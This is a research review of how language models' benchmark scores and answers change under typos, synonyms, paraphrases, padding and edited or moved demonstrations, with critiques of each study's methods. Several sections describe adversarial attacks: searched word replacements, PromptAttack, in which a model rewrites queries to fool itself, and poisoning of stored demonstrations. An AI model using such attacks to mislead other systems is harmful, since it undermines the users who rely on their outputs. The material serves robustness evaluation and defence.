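In more recent results, the total score stays stable while individual answers change. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write twelve versions of the instructions for multiple-choice and free-form tests. The study tried these versions on seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and used a language model to judge the answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve versions ranged from about half a point to two points, depending on the model.

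Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test. The table shows how often a question had the same result, right or wrong, with all twelve versions.

| Test | Type of answer | Same result every time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 86 |
| OpenbookQA | Multiple choice | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 52 |
| SimpleQA | Free-form (short facts) | 88 |
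| MATH | Free-form (mathematics) | 68 |
| NarrativeQA | Free-form (questions on stories) | 66 |

They take this as evidence that the instruction's wording has minimal impact. That fits the total scores, but on almost half the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, at least one of the twelve versions changed the result. A question that the model always gets wrong also counts as stable. The multiple-choice rows come from Gemma 2 and the others from GPT-4.1-mini, so comparing them doesn't show whether free-form answers are more sensitive.

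For back-translation itself, *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) compares English multiple-choice questions with versions that had gone into Chinese and back:

| Test and model | Questions | Original (%) | Back-translated (%) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU, GPT-4o | 209 | 81.8 | 78.9 | 10 | 4 |
| MMMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 209 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 11 | 10 |
| MMMLU, GPT-5.4-mini | 169 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 12 | 4 |
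| Belebele, GPT-4o | 87 | 97.7 | 95.4 | 2 | 0 |

MMMLU is a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test, and Belebele tests reading comprehension. Accuracy fell in every row, but the samples are small. The largest loss, for GPT-5.4-mini, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 9.5 points, but a simpler test that only counts the changed answers isn't significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.077). The study left out back-translations that shared too little wording with the original, so a careless translation might lower accuracy more.

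Some of the drop in accuracy on reworded test questions may come from memorization rather than sensitivity to wording. A model that saw the questions in training could remember the answers, and rewording would take away that advantage. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) suggests this as one reason why Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse on paraphrased science questions. If so, the original wording should help most on older tests, which have had longer to leak into training data. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) looked for that pattern in 34 models and found a tendency in that direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

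The choice of questions can also exaggerate the effect. *RoParQ* (2025), a collection of paraphrased questions, includes only questions that a judge model handled well in some wordings and badly in others. It is useful for training and comparing models, but a failure rate measured on it would overstate how often rewording matters.

Findings conflict on how much changing a prompt's sentence structure affects performance. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* reports that models often fail on medical questions after such changes. Kostić and colleagues found that restructuring lowered MMLU scores by only 1.6 points. The edits in the healthcare study could also replace phrases with related ones, so the new structure may not be the only cause of the failures.

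### Robust models or easy paraphrases?

In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases written by GPT-4o lowered scores by about a point or less for every model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may really be robust to rewording, or that a language model may make questions easier when it rewrites them, by using more standard language or a style that other models handle well.

A paraphrase could make a question easier by using more standard wording. Suppose a question asks "Which of these don't plants need for making their food?" and the rewrite asks "Which of the following is not required for photosynthesis?" The meaning is nearly the same, but the rewrite uses the textbook term. If unfamiliar wording lowered a model's test score by three points and more standard wording raised it by two, the score would fall by only one point overall, even though the model was quite sensitive to wording.

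Rewording by a language model can still lower scores. Kostić and colleagues used a model to generate their synonyms, and scores fell, though some of the synonyms damaged the questions. A direct test would have people and a language model reword the same questions under the same rules. If only the model's versions left scores unchanged, that would favour the second explanation.

A robust model should change few answers, so counting the changes also helps. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by less than half a point after back-translation, yet 21 of its 209 answers switched between right and wrong. Some of those switches may be random. Hua and colleagues reduced this randomness by having the model always choose the most probable next token, but at least one of the twelve instructions still changed the result on 27% of the questions that people had checked. That is hard to reconcile with models being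 robust to rewording. It doesn't show that the paraphrases were easier, because any rewording could change the result on a borderline question in either direction.

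## Which kind of edit does most damage, and to which tasks?

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues made the first broad comparison of these edits in *PromptRobust*. They found that replacing words did more harm than misspelling them, and later papers still cite that ranking. The models they tested are several generations old, and later tests have often produced a different ranking.

### How the comparison worked

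The study covered eight tasks and 13 datasets. In eight of the datasets, the model picks a label, for instance whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions. In the other four datasets, the model has to generate its answers: short answers about a passage (SQuAD V2), translations (two datasets) and solutions to maths problems.

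For each dataset, Zhu and colleagues wrote ten instructions that state the task and ten that give the model a role, such as "In the role of a sentiment analysis tool". They also made a version of each with three demonstrations, which gives four types of prompt. For each model, they attacked the three prompts of each type that scored best before any edits. Selecting prompts this way can itself make the later drop look larger.

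The tests used seven attacks on the instruction. DeepWordBug and TextBugger add typos, TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, and the semantic attack uses instructions translated from other languages. CheckList and StressTest add irrelevant text. CheckList appends a random string of ten letters and digits, and StressTest appends a phrase such as "and true is true".

Combining five models, 13 datasets, 12 prompts and seven attacks would make 5,460 altered prompts. Vicuna and Llama 2 gave meaningless output on the four datasets with generated answers, so removing those 672 prompts leaves 4,788. A sixth model, GPT-4, received only the altered prompts that had worked on ChatGPT. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later included the same attacks in *PromptBench*, a public software library with a similar name.

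### Results by kind of edit

The table gives the mean performance drop rate (PDR) for each attack over all models, datasets and prompts.

| Attack | Edit | Mean PDR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Replaced words | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| TextFooler | Replaced words | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Semantic | Translated instructions | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| TextBugger | Typos | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| DeepWordBug | Typos | 0.17 | 0.26 |
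| CheckList | Random string added | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| StressTest | Irrelevant phrase added | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The paper's introduction puts the loss from word-level attacks at 39%, which doesn't match the 33% and 31% in its results.

The standard deviations are about as large as the means or larger, so the average is a poor guide to what one altered instruction will do. A mean loss of 0.33 could come from every instruction losing a third of its score, with a standard deviation of zero, or from a third of the instructions losing everything and the rest losing nothing, with a standard deviation of 0.47. BERT-Attack's standard deviation of 0.34 is nearer the second case. Part of the spread comes from differences between models, but even on ChatGPT alone, BERT-Attack's mean and standard deviation were both 0.34.

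Some of the extra damage from replacing words comes from edits that changed the task, such as "calculate the address". When Zhu and colleagues excluded the altered prompts that human judges had rejected, the ranking of the attacks stayed the same, but the gap between BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug shrank from 0.16 to 0.11.

Adding a random string unrelated to the task lowered scores by an average of 12%. Some of the harm from typos may therefore come from having something odd in the instruction, whether or not the model can still recognize the misspelled word.

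### Models, demonstrations and transfer

Replaced words did the most damage to every model, but the size of the loss varied enormously:

| Model | All attacks | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
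| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Before any attack, Vicuna averaged 21% on the SST-2 film reviews, where guessing would give about 50%, so many of its replies probably contained no label that the scoring program could recognise. Llama 2 started at 90% on SST-2 and lost 24% of that score under attack. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, it started at 49% and lost 84%. The two models' high PDRs seem to reflect trouble producing the required answer format as much as sensitivity to wording.

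GPT-4's low figure is not comparable with ChatGPT's, because nobody searched for prompts that would harm GPT-4. It is fairer to compare GPT-4 with Flan-T5-large and Flan-UL2, which were also tested with ChatGPT's prompts. Although they received the prompts that had hurt ChatGPT most, these two models lost only about 3% and 2% on average over the seven attacks, while GPT-4 lost 8%. By that measure GPT-4 was the least robust of the three.

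Transfer was generally weak and erratic. BERT-Attack prompts found on Flan-T5-large, which has only 0.8 billion parameters, lowered ChatGPT's score by 18%, about half the drop caused by prompts found on ChatGPT itself. Typos found on Flan-T5-large lowered it by 4% or less. The same BERT-Attack prompts gave Vicuna a PDR of −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67, so its scores more than doubled on average. PDR can't rise above 1, but it has no lower limit. A prompt that goes from 5% to 20% has a PDR of −3, so a few edits that happen to help prompts scoring near zero can dominate the average.

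Prompts with three demonstrations lost 21% on average, while those without lost 33% or 34%. Giving the model a role made almost no difference. The attacks left the demonstrations alone, so they still showed the task and the expected form of the answer when the instruction was damaged. The benefit varied a lot between datasets. For task-style instructions, demonstrations cut the loss from 43% to 16% on QQP, which tests whether two questions are duplicates, but only from 33% to 31% on RTE, which tests whether one text implies another.

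### Classification against generation

In *PromptRobust*, the two word-replacing attacks had PDRs of 0.31 to 0.52 on the classification datasets, 0.10 to 0.27 on translation and 0.42 to 0.49 on mathematics. Some of the large gap between classification and translation may come from the models tested, because only the classification figures include Vicuna and Llama 2, the two most fragile models.

The next table shows the published PDRs averaged over all seven attacks, first for the five models that the attacks searched against and then for the three that were run on every test (Flan-T5-large, Flan-UL2 and ChatGPT).

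| Task | Five models | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (eight datasets) | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reading comprehension | – | 0.12 |
| Translation (two datasets) | – | 0.13 |
| Mathematics | – | 0.26 |

On the same models, classification and translation lose about the same share of the score, and only mathematics stands out. But the mathematics figure rests on few correct answers. The models solved about 22 of the 160 problems (14%) with unedited prompts, so a PDR of 0.49 means about 11 fewer correct answers.

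The same PDR can reflect different amounts of damage on different tasks, because a changed instruction affects scores differently under different scoring rules. Accuracy gives each answer full credit or none. If an altered instruction makes a model write "The reviewer enjoyed it" instead of "positive", the score for that query falls from one to zero, even though the model understood the review. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which a misspelt instruction led a model to answer a sentiment query with "None of the above choices".

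For reading comprehension they used F1, which gives partial credit for shared words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is the share of the reply's words that are in the correct answer, and *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that are in the reply. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model replies "It was Marie Curie", *P* is 0.5, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The metric for translation is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference translation. An unwanted introductory sentence lowers BLEU, but the translation that follows still earns credit. Good translations can also score low if their wording differs from the reference, and the models here started at only 0.18 to 0.34 out of 1.

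Kostić and colleagues scored the same SQuAD answers in three ways and found that the measured loss depended on the scoring rule. When they replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4.1-nano lost 5.3 points on exact match, 4.0 on F1 and 2.1 on a measure that accepts answers with a similar meaning. Across their 23 models, synonyms lowered the average score by about 11% on multiple-choice MMLU, but by only about 4% on SQuAD and on free-form clinical questions, where a model graded the answers against a list of criteria. The MMLU edits also changed the answer options, so the scoring rule isn't the only difference between the tasks.

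A model may also need little from its instruction to translate. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) put errors into translation instructions for six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but left the language names and the sentence to translate intact. Scores fell mostly because the models added unwanted text, such as an explanation or a copy of the prompt, and less often because the translation itself was worse. Even when a person could not read the rest of the instruction, the models often produced a valid translation.

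Another way to compare tasks is to ignore correctness and measure how much a rewording changes the probability of a response. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, define the sensitivity of a model to *N* equivalent prompts as

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

where *y* with subscript *j* is the model's response to prompt *x* with the same subscript, and *L* is the length of that response in tokens. The value is zero if every response stays equally likely under every prompt. These are the results for the chat version of Llama-3-8B:

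| Change | Multiple choice (MMLU) | Open-ended requests (Alpaca) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrase | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Different template | 1.05 | 0.15 |

Changing the template, the fixed layout around the question, had the largest effect of any edit on multiple-choice questions for all eight models. Paraphrasing had the largest effect on open-ended requests for six of them. This difference arises partly because the measured effect is divided by answer length. A new template mostly affects how an answer begins, and the first few tokens make up most of a multiple-choice answer but very little of a long one.

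### When the output has to be exact

A small mistake in code can make the whole output wrong. In *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, turned questions about American geography (GeoQuery) and academic papers (Scholar) into SQL database queries. They ran each query and counted it as correct if it returned the right result.

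They edited only the question, not the instruction. For each edit, a program made 20 versions and kept the ten most similar to the original, and a human expert picked the best of those. Nobody chose versions for how much they lowered Codex's accuracy. The table gives the percentage of Codex's queries that were correct when the prompt had no demonstrations.

| Edit to the question | GeoQuery | Scholar |
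|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 12.2 |
| Two words misspelt | 53.9 | 11.4 |
| Two words deleted | 50.6 | 10.5 |
| Two words replaced | 42.3 | 8.4 |
| Two words inserted | 38.5 | 8.3 |
| Two words swapped | 37.4 | 8.3 |
| Irrelevant questions added | 35.7 | 7.9 |
| Whole question paraphrased | 31.9 | 5.2 |

Typos did the least harm, although Zhuo and colleagues expected them to be among the worst edits. The GeoQuery percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 182, so typos apparently reduced the number of correct answers by six and paraphrases reduced it by 46.

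Some of the larger losses may have little to do with understanding. In one example, a paraphrase changed "what can you tell me about the population of missouri" to "What information can you provide on Missouri's population?", which capitalizes the state's name. The prompt asked for SQLite, a version of SQL that by default treats "missouri" and "Missouri" as different when checking whether two pieces of text are equal. If the database stores names in lower case, a query that copies the capital letter finds nothing. The replacement words were also not always synonyms, and one edit to the same question changed "can" to "will" and "the" to "a".

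On Scholar, three demonstrations lowered the scores for five of the seven edits, but ten demonstrations raised all seven scores. On GeoQuery, demonstrations raised every score but didn't close the gap between original and edited questions. With 50 demonstrations, Codex got 84.6% of the original questions right and 57.3% of the paraphrased ones. That difference grew from 25 points to 27, while PDR fell from 0.44 to 0.32 because the score on the original questions was higher. Higher original scores could also explain part of the apparent benefit of demonstrations in *PromptRobust*.

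Newer models still make more errors when database questions are paraphrased. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, paraphrased questions from Spider, a standard test of turning questions into SQL queries. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 66.9% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 62.9% to 42.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

A model can also write a different query that returns the same result. *SQLStructEval* (2026) sampled several queries per question and recorded which structure each model used most often. At least one paraphrase changed GPT-5-mini's most common structure on 180 of 200 questions. Across the paraphrases, GPT-5-mini produced an average of 13.2 different structures per question, compared with 1.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. These counts don't measure how many of the queries were wrong.

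### Do typos or synonyms do more harm?

Several later studies reverse the order that Zhu and colleagues found. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested GPT-4o on edited text from a collection of human preferences between long answers. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, made random edits to encyclopaedia text and measured how far the continuation written by GPT-2 changed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Only the figures within a row are comparable:

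| Study and measure | Typos | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, PDR | 0.17–0.21 | 0.31–0.33 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, points lost on GeoQuery | 3.3 | 14.8 |
| *LFQA-HP-1M*, share of score lost | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| Chan and colleagues, change in output at a 5% rate | 0.51 | 0.13 |

*Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2025) also found that typos changed generated programs much more than synonyms did, in four models including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The study compared the programs' structure but didn't check whether the programs worked. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues found that typos and stray spaces did more harm than paraphrases.

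The number of words affected explains part of the disagreement. Chan and colleagues set the typo rate per character and the synonym rate per word, as did Paleyes and colleagues. If each letter has a 5% chance of changing, about 23% of five-letter words will contain a typo, while a 5% synonym rate changes one word in 20. Chan and colleagues also tried synonyms at a 30% rate, which changed the output by 0.42, so typos are only slightly worse when a similar number of words are altered. When Zhuo and colleagues changed exactly two words in each case, the replacements did more damage.

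Searching for the worst edit probably also favours word replacements, because the search can find the few that change the task, such as "sum" for "answer". Chan and colleagues found that token swaps chosen with the model's gradients did more harm than random swaps at the same positions in all six small models they tested. The edits in *LFQA-HP-1M* also came from searches, using TextFooler and DeepWordBug, but those searches targeted a small classifier called ModernBERT. A replacement that exploits a quirk of ModernBERT may have no effect on GPT-4o, whereas a misspelling is still an error in the text whichever model processes it.

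Schmidtová and colleagues found that, among realistic mistakes in translation instructions, spelling errors did the most harm, while a language learner's simplified phrasing did little harm and sometimes helped. They ranked the errors by how closely translation quality followed the instruction's similarity to the original, with a correlation of 0.49 for ordinary spelling errors and 0.18 for simplified phrasing. These correlations measure how regularly quality falls as errors accumulate, not how far it falls. Most realistic errors mattered less than the choice among four correctly written starting instructions.

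## Does it matter which part of the prompt is altered?

A developer normally writes the instruction and a user supplies the query, but demonstrations can come from many people. A developer may write them, copy them from a public dataset, or have software pick stored examples that resemble each query. If software picks them, anyone whose text gets into the store can affect the answers other people receive. For example, a customer's complaint might be stored as a labelled example of a complaint.

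No study has applied the same edits to the instruction, the demonstrations and the query under the same conditions. The closest is *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, which divides long prompts into components and alters one at a time.

### Which components are fragile?

The study used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and four tasks: judging whether a text answers a medical question, translating Latin, counting the changes needed to make a password strong, and writing code. A language model sorted each prompt's sentences into five components: a role ("As a cybersecurity expert..."), a directive that states the task, additional information, output formatting and examples. The researchers then altered a component by inserting stray symbols, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words or rewriting a sentence. In a separate test, they deleted the whole component.

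The table shows failure rates in percent, averaged over models and tasks. The middle column is the mean for the four smaller edits.

| Component altered | Smaller edits | Component deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 52.3 | 53.4 |
| Examples | 53.5 | 54.8 |
| Output formatting | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Additional information | 55.4 | 61.8 |
| Directive | 60.3 | 84.7 |
| Control (no meaningful component) | 54.6 | 61.4 |

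The paper calls these attack success rates, but its formula counts every wrong answer, including those the model would have given anyway. The rates should therefore be compared with the control's, and only the directive's is clearly higher, by about six points for the smaller edits. The paper also describes additional information as fragile, although the failure rates for that component are within a point of the control's.

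Even the result for the directive is hard to interpret, because the directive includes the query. In the password task, the directive ends with the password, so a stray symbol there can change the correct answer. Deleting the directive also deletes the question, so the 84.7% does not measure sensitivity to wording.

The paper's headline failure rates are higher because they cover only the 20% of altered prompts whose perplexity rose most, which are the least natural ones. This filter raised the failure rate by about seven points for both the directive and the control, so the gap between them did not change.

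Within any one component, the effects of the four smaller edits differed by less than two points. At this rate of editing, whether an edit was in the directive mattered more than whether it was a typo or a synonym.

### Asking a model to rewrite the query

PromptAttack, the method in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, alters the query, which is the part an outsider can most easily reach. It gives the model a text with its correct label and asks for a new version that means the same but should receive a different label. Each request also specifies one of nine edits, such as misspelling at most two words, replacing at most two with synonyms, paraphrasing, or adding a meaningless handle like "@kjdjq2". The attacker tries all nine versions on the same model and keeps one that works.

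The automatic filter for changed meaning rejects texts in which typos or word changes affect more than 15% of the words. Edits to the whole sentence have no such limit, so the filter instead requires a minimum BERTScore, a measure of similarity based on word vectors. That minimum is the average score for AdvGLUE, an older collection of altered texts.

The researchers measured success on five classification tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and used two versions of one of them. These are the percentages of originally correct answers that turned wrong:

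| Task | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 56.0 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 37.0 | 23.8 | 48.7 |
| Does one text imply another? (MNLI, matched) | 44.0 | 63.1 | 69.9 |
| The same (MNLI, mismatched) | 43.5 | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| The same, smaller dataset (RTE) | 34.3 | 34.8 | 39.6 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 40.4 | 45.6 | 78.4 |
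| Average | 42.5 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

Adding five examples of the requested edit raised GPT-3.5's rate on film reviews to 75.2% but lowered the average for both Llama models. The smaller Llama model often copied the arrow that separated "before" from "after" in the examples, and the filter rejected the resulting texts.

With those examples, if the nine edits had worked independently, at least one would have fooled GPT-3.5 on almost 70% of the texts. The actual figure was 48%, which suggests that several edits tend to succeed on the same texts.

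Some of the successful changes clearly preserve the meaning. Changing "this just felt like it did" to "this just simply felt like it did" turned a negative label positive. Others alter the meaning, as when "really bad movies" became "really sad movies" in another review, a one-letter change that is well within a 15% limit. The paper also reports that adding ":)" can make GPT-3.5 answer incorrectly, but a smiling face itself conveys sentiment, which is what the test measures.

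These queries transferred well between models, unlike the altered instructions in *PromptRobust*. Queries that GPT-3.5 generated to attack itself made Llama-2-13B mislabel 74% of the texts it had originally labelled correctly. An attacker could therefore prepare a misleading review using one model without knowing exactly which model will read it.

### Accidental changes to the query

Queries altered at random, without a search for harmful edits, also cause errors. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, altered grade-school maths questions from GSM8K this way. They made typos by swapping two neighbouring letters in about a tenth of the words. They also used WordNet to replace about a fifth of the nouns and verbs with synonyms, aiming to change a similar number of words.

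Synonyms lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 9.7 to 12.2 percentage points, typos by 3.4 to 4.4, and repeating one of the question's sentences by 4.6 to 6.2. Each range covers the different ways the model was prompted to reason.

WordNet may explain some of the extra damage from synonyms. One altered question is about how much a woman earns "every sidereal day", which is about four minutes shorter than an ordinary day. Another contains the phrase "three repasts per day". A person could still solve both problems, but "sidereal" adds a distinction that the original question didn't have.

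### Altering the demonstrations alone

An attacker can also change a model's answer without altering the query. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) edited only the text of the demonstrations and kept their labels. Using a search adapted from TextBugger, they try typos and word replacements and keep whichever change most lowers the probability of the correct answer to a particular query. Each demonstration must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its original. They check each one separately because, in a long prompt, a badly damaged example would hardly affect the similarity of the whole.

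In one case, LLaMA-7B, the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models, had to classify an encyclopaedia entry about a footballer. With the original demonstrations, it gave "athlete" a probability of 89%. After a few edits to the entries in the demonstrations, such as changing "River" to "Rievr", it answered "artist" with a probability of 48%.

The attack became more successful as the number of demonstrations grew. On DBPedia, the encyclopaedia dataset, it changed 59% of LLaMA-7B's correct answers with one demonstration and 98% with eight. With more demonstrations, the attack has more words to alter.

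The near-total success depends on making new edits for every query. Wang and colleagues also searched for one set of edited demonstrations that would mislead the model on 15 queries at once, then tested it on queries that the search had not used. These are LLaMA-7B's accuracies with eight demonstrations:

| Dataset | No edits | New edits for each query | One set of edits, unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
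| DBPedia | 77.8 | 1.8 | 21.7 |
| SST-2 | 92.2 | 40.2 | 55.3 |
| Question types (TREC) | 58.4 | 5.4 | 29.7 |
| RTE | 61.8 | 0.0 | 57.7 |

(The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which accuracy without edits was up to about two points higher.) On RTE, the attack could reverse every correct answer when it chose edits for each query separately, but a shared set of edits lowered accuracy by only about six points. The model was only slightly better than guessing on this two-way task, so a small shift in its output was enough to change any single answer, but the same edits would not consistently shift different queries toward the wrong answer.

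The shared edits are the more realistic danger, because someone who plants examples in a store usually can't see later queries. The examples would also pass a check for wrong labels. But the search still needs the model's output probabilities and control over the whole set of demonstrations, which someone who contributes one record wouldn't have. The models tested were small and are now old. In the component study, random edits to the examples did no more harm than the control.

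### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

A demonstration can do harm even if it contains no errors and nobody chose it to mislead. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) put 32 labelled sentences before each SST-2 query and replaced between 25% and 100% of them with edited versions, leaving the queries unchanged. They repeated each test with 100 random seeds to vary which demonstrations were replaced.

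These edits reverse the sentiment, and the label changes to match. For example, replacing "can" with "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" changes it from positive to negative. The new pair is correct, but the edit doesn't preserve meaning as typos or synonyms should. The table gives mean accuracy on the unaltered queries, by share of demonstrations replaced.

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
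|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Most of the loss came when few or no ordinary examples remained. Misleading demonstrations hurt Llama-2-7B more than irrelevant facts such as "The sun rises in the east", which gave it no evidence about the task. The model still scored 85.6% when all 32 demonstrations were irrelevant.

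The study's logic and mathematics tests do preserve the answer. In the logic tests, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the eight demonstrations and shuffled the premises, but kept the reasoning and the conclusion. On the hardest problems, altering all eight demonstrations lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 67.6% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 75.0% to 69.7% for Llama-3.1-70B, but by only half a point for Qwen3.5-27B. On the easiest problems, accuracy did not consistently fall. For nine of the twelve models, the altered demonstrations still gave better results on the hard problems than no demonstrations.

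They added irrelevant numbers to 16 worked math problems, such as the weight of some marbles when the question asks how many there are. The only large drop on the more complex problems was in Llama-2-7B, a small, old model, which fell from 50.5% to 28.2%. The 13B and 70B versions didn't get worse on those problems, but the 70B version lost 6.4 points on the simple ones.

### Why altered demonstrations can also help

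Zheng and Saparov seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. When they altered the GSM8K question, GPT-3.5's accuracy was an average of 3.5 points higher if they also altered all eight demonstrations in the same way than if they left the demonstrations unaltered. The gain ranged from 1.1 to 11.4 points across prompting methods and kinds of edit other than typos. Typos in the demonstrations brought no improvement, which they suggest is because the model had already seen plenty of typos in training.

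The two results fit together because Zheng and Saparov altered the queries as well, while Qiu and colleagues' main tests left them alone. Qiu and colleagues also ran the matching test for sentiment. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Demonstrations | Ordinary queries | Altered queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| All ordinary | 100.0 | 48.0 |
| All altered | 56.9 | 88.7 |

The model could handle both ordinary and altered queries without demonstrations. It failed when only the demonstrations or only the query was altered, and the harm was equal in both cases. On altered queries, switching from ordinary to altered demonstrations raised accuracy for 11 of the 15 models tested.

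A shortcut based on single words would produce this pattern. If every demonstration that contains a word like "wonderful" also contains "can't" and has a negative label, a model might learn to associate "wonderful" with "negative" and then label an ordinary favourable review negative. Qiu and colleagues similarly propose that the model treats the reversal as part of the rule for the task. Their sentiment test is an extreme case, though, because a typo or a good synonym doesn't reverse the link between a word and a label. That may be one reason Zheng and Saparov's gains were much smaller.

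The same edited examples can help or harm a developer, depending on what users send. Demonstrations reduced the damage from an altered instruction in *PromptRobust*, but they don't offer that protection when the query no longer resembles them.

### Where the demonstrations go

Moving the whole block of demonstrations changes no words and keeps the demonstrations in the same order. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested four positions for a block of five demonstrations on ten open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two positions were in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer's software places before the user's message. The other two were in the user's message, one before the query and one after it.

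| Position | Mean accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| Start of system prompt | 68.9 |
| End of system prompt | 69.5 |
| User's message, before the query | 68.7 |
| User's message, after the query | 45.2 |
| No demonstrations | 33.6 |

Only the position after the query was clearly worse. A separate comparison in the paper shows a loss of 18 to 21 points, slightly less than this table implies, and no significant difference among the other three positions. Cobbina and Zhou report that early positions do best on average, but on MMLU this means only that examples work better before the query than after it. The paper also describes the largest effect inconsistently, as gains of up to 6 points in one place and swings of up to 20 or 50 points in others.

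The 33.6% score without demonstrations is very low for a four-way choice on which guessing scores 25%, especially as some of the models were large. The scoring program may have rejected many replies because of their format. Putting demonstrations after the query could cause a similar problem, because the model then reads an already answered example last, several examples after the question it has to answer.

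Individual answers were less stable than the averages. For the smallest Qwen model, moving the demonstrations changed up to 45.5% of its predictions on news topics. The best position also varied with the model and task, so Cobbina and Zhou advise users to test the placement instead of relying on a default. On grade-school maths, moving the demonstrations from the start of the system prompt to after the query cut the share of improved answers from 42% to 11% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

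## Are newer and larger models still affected?

Many of the largest effects described so far come from models several years old, such as GPT-3 and Vicuna. The broadest test of stronger models is *Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta and two universities last revised in October 2026. They edited the questions in eight benchmarks and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three Qwen3 models and three Llama 3 models.

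Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. MMLU, ARC and GPQA test knowledge, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and MathQA and LogiQA test mathematics and logic. The other two are the HumanEval programming problems and the GSM8K maths problems. The edits fall into four groups:

| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces, missing common words such as "of" |
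| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanation |
| Paraphrase | GPT-4o changes the words, the sentence structure, or whatever it likes |

The next table gives accuracy on the unedited multiple-choice questions, without demonstrations, and the percentage points that each model lost.

| Model | Unedited | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
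|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
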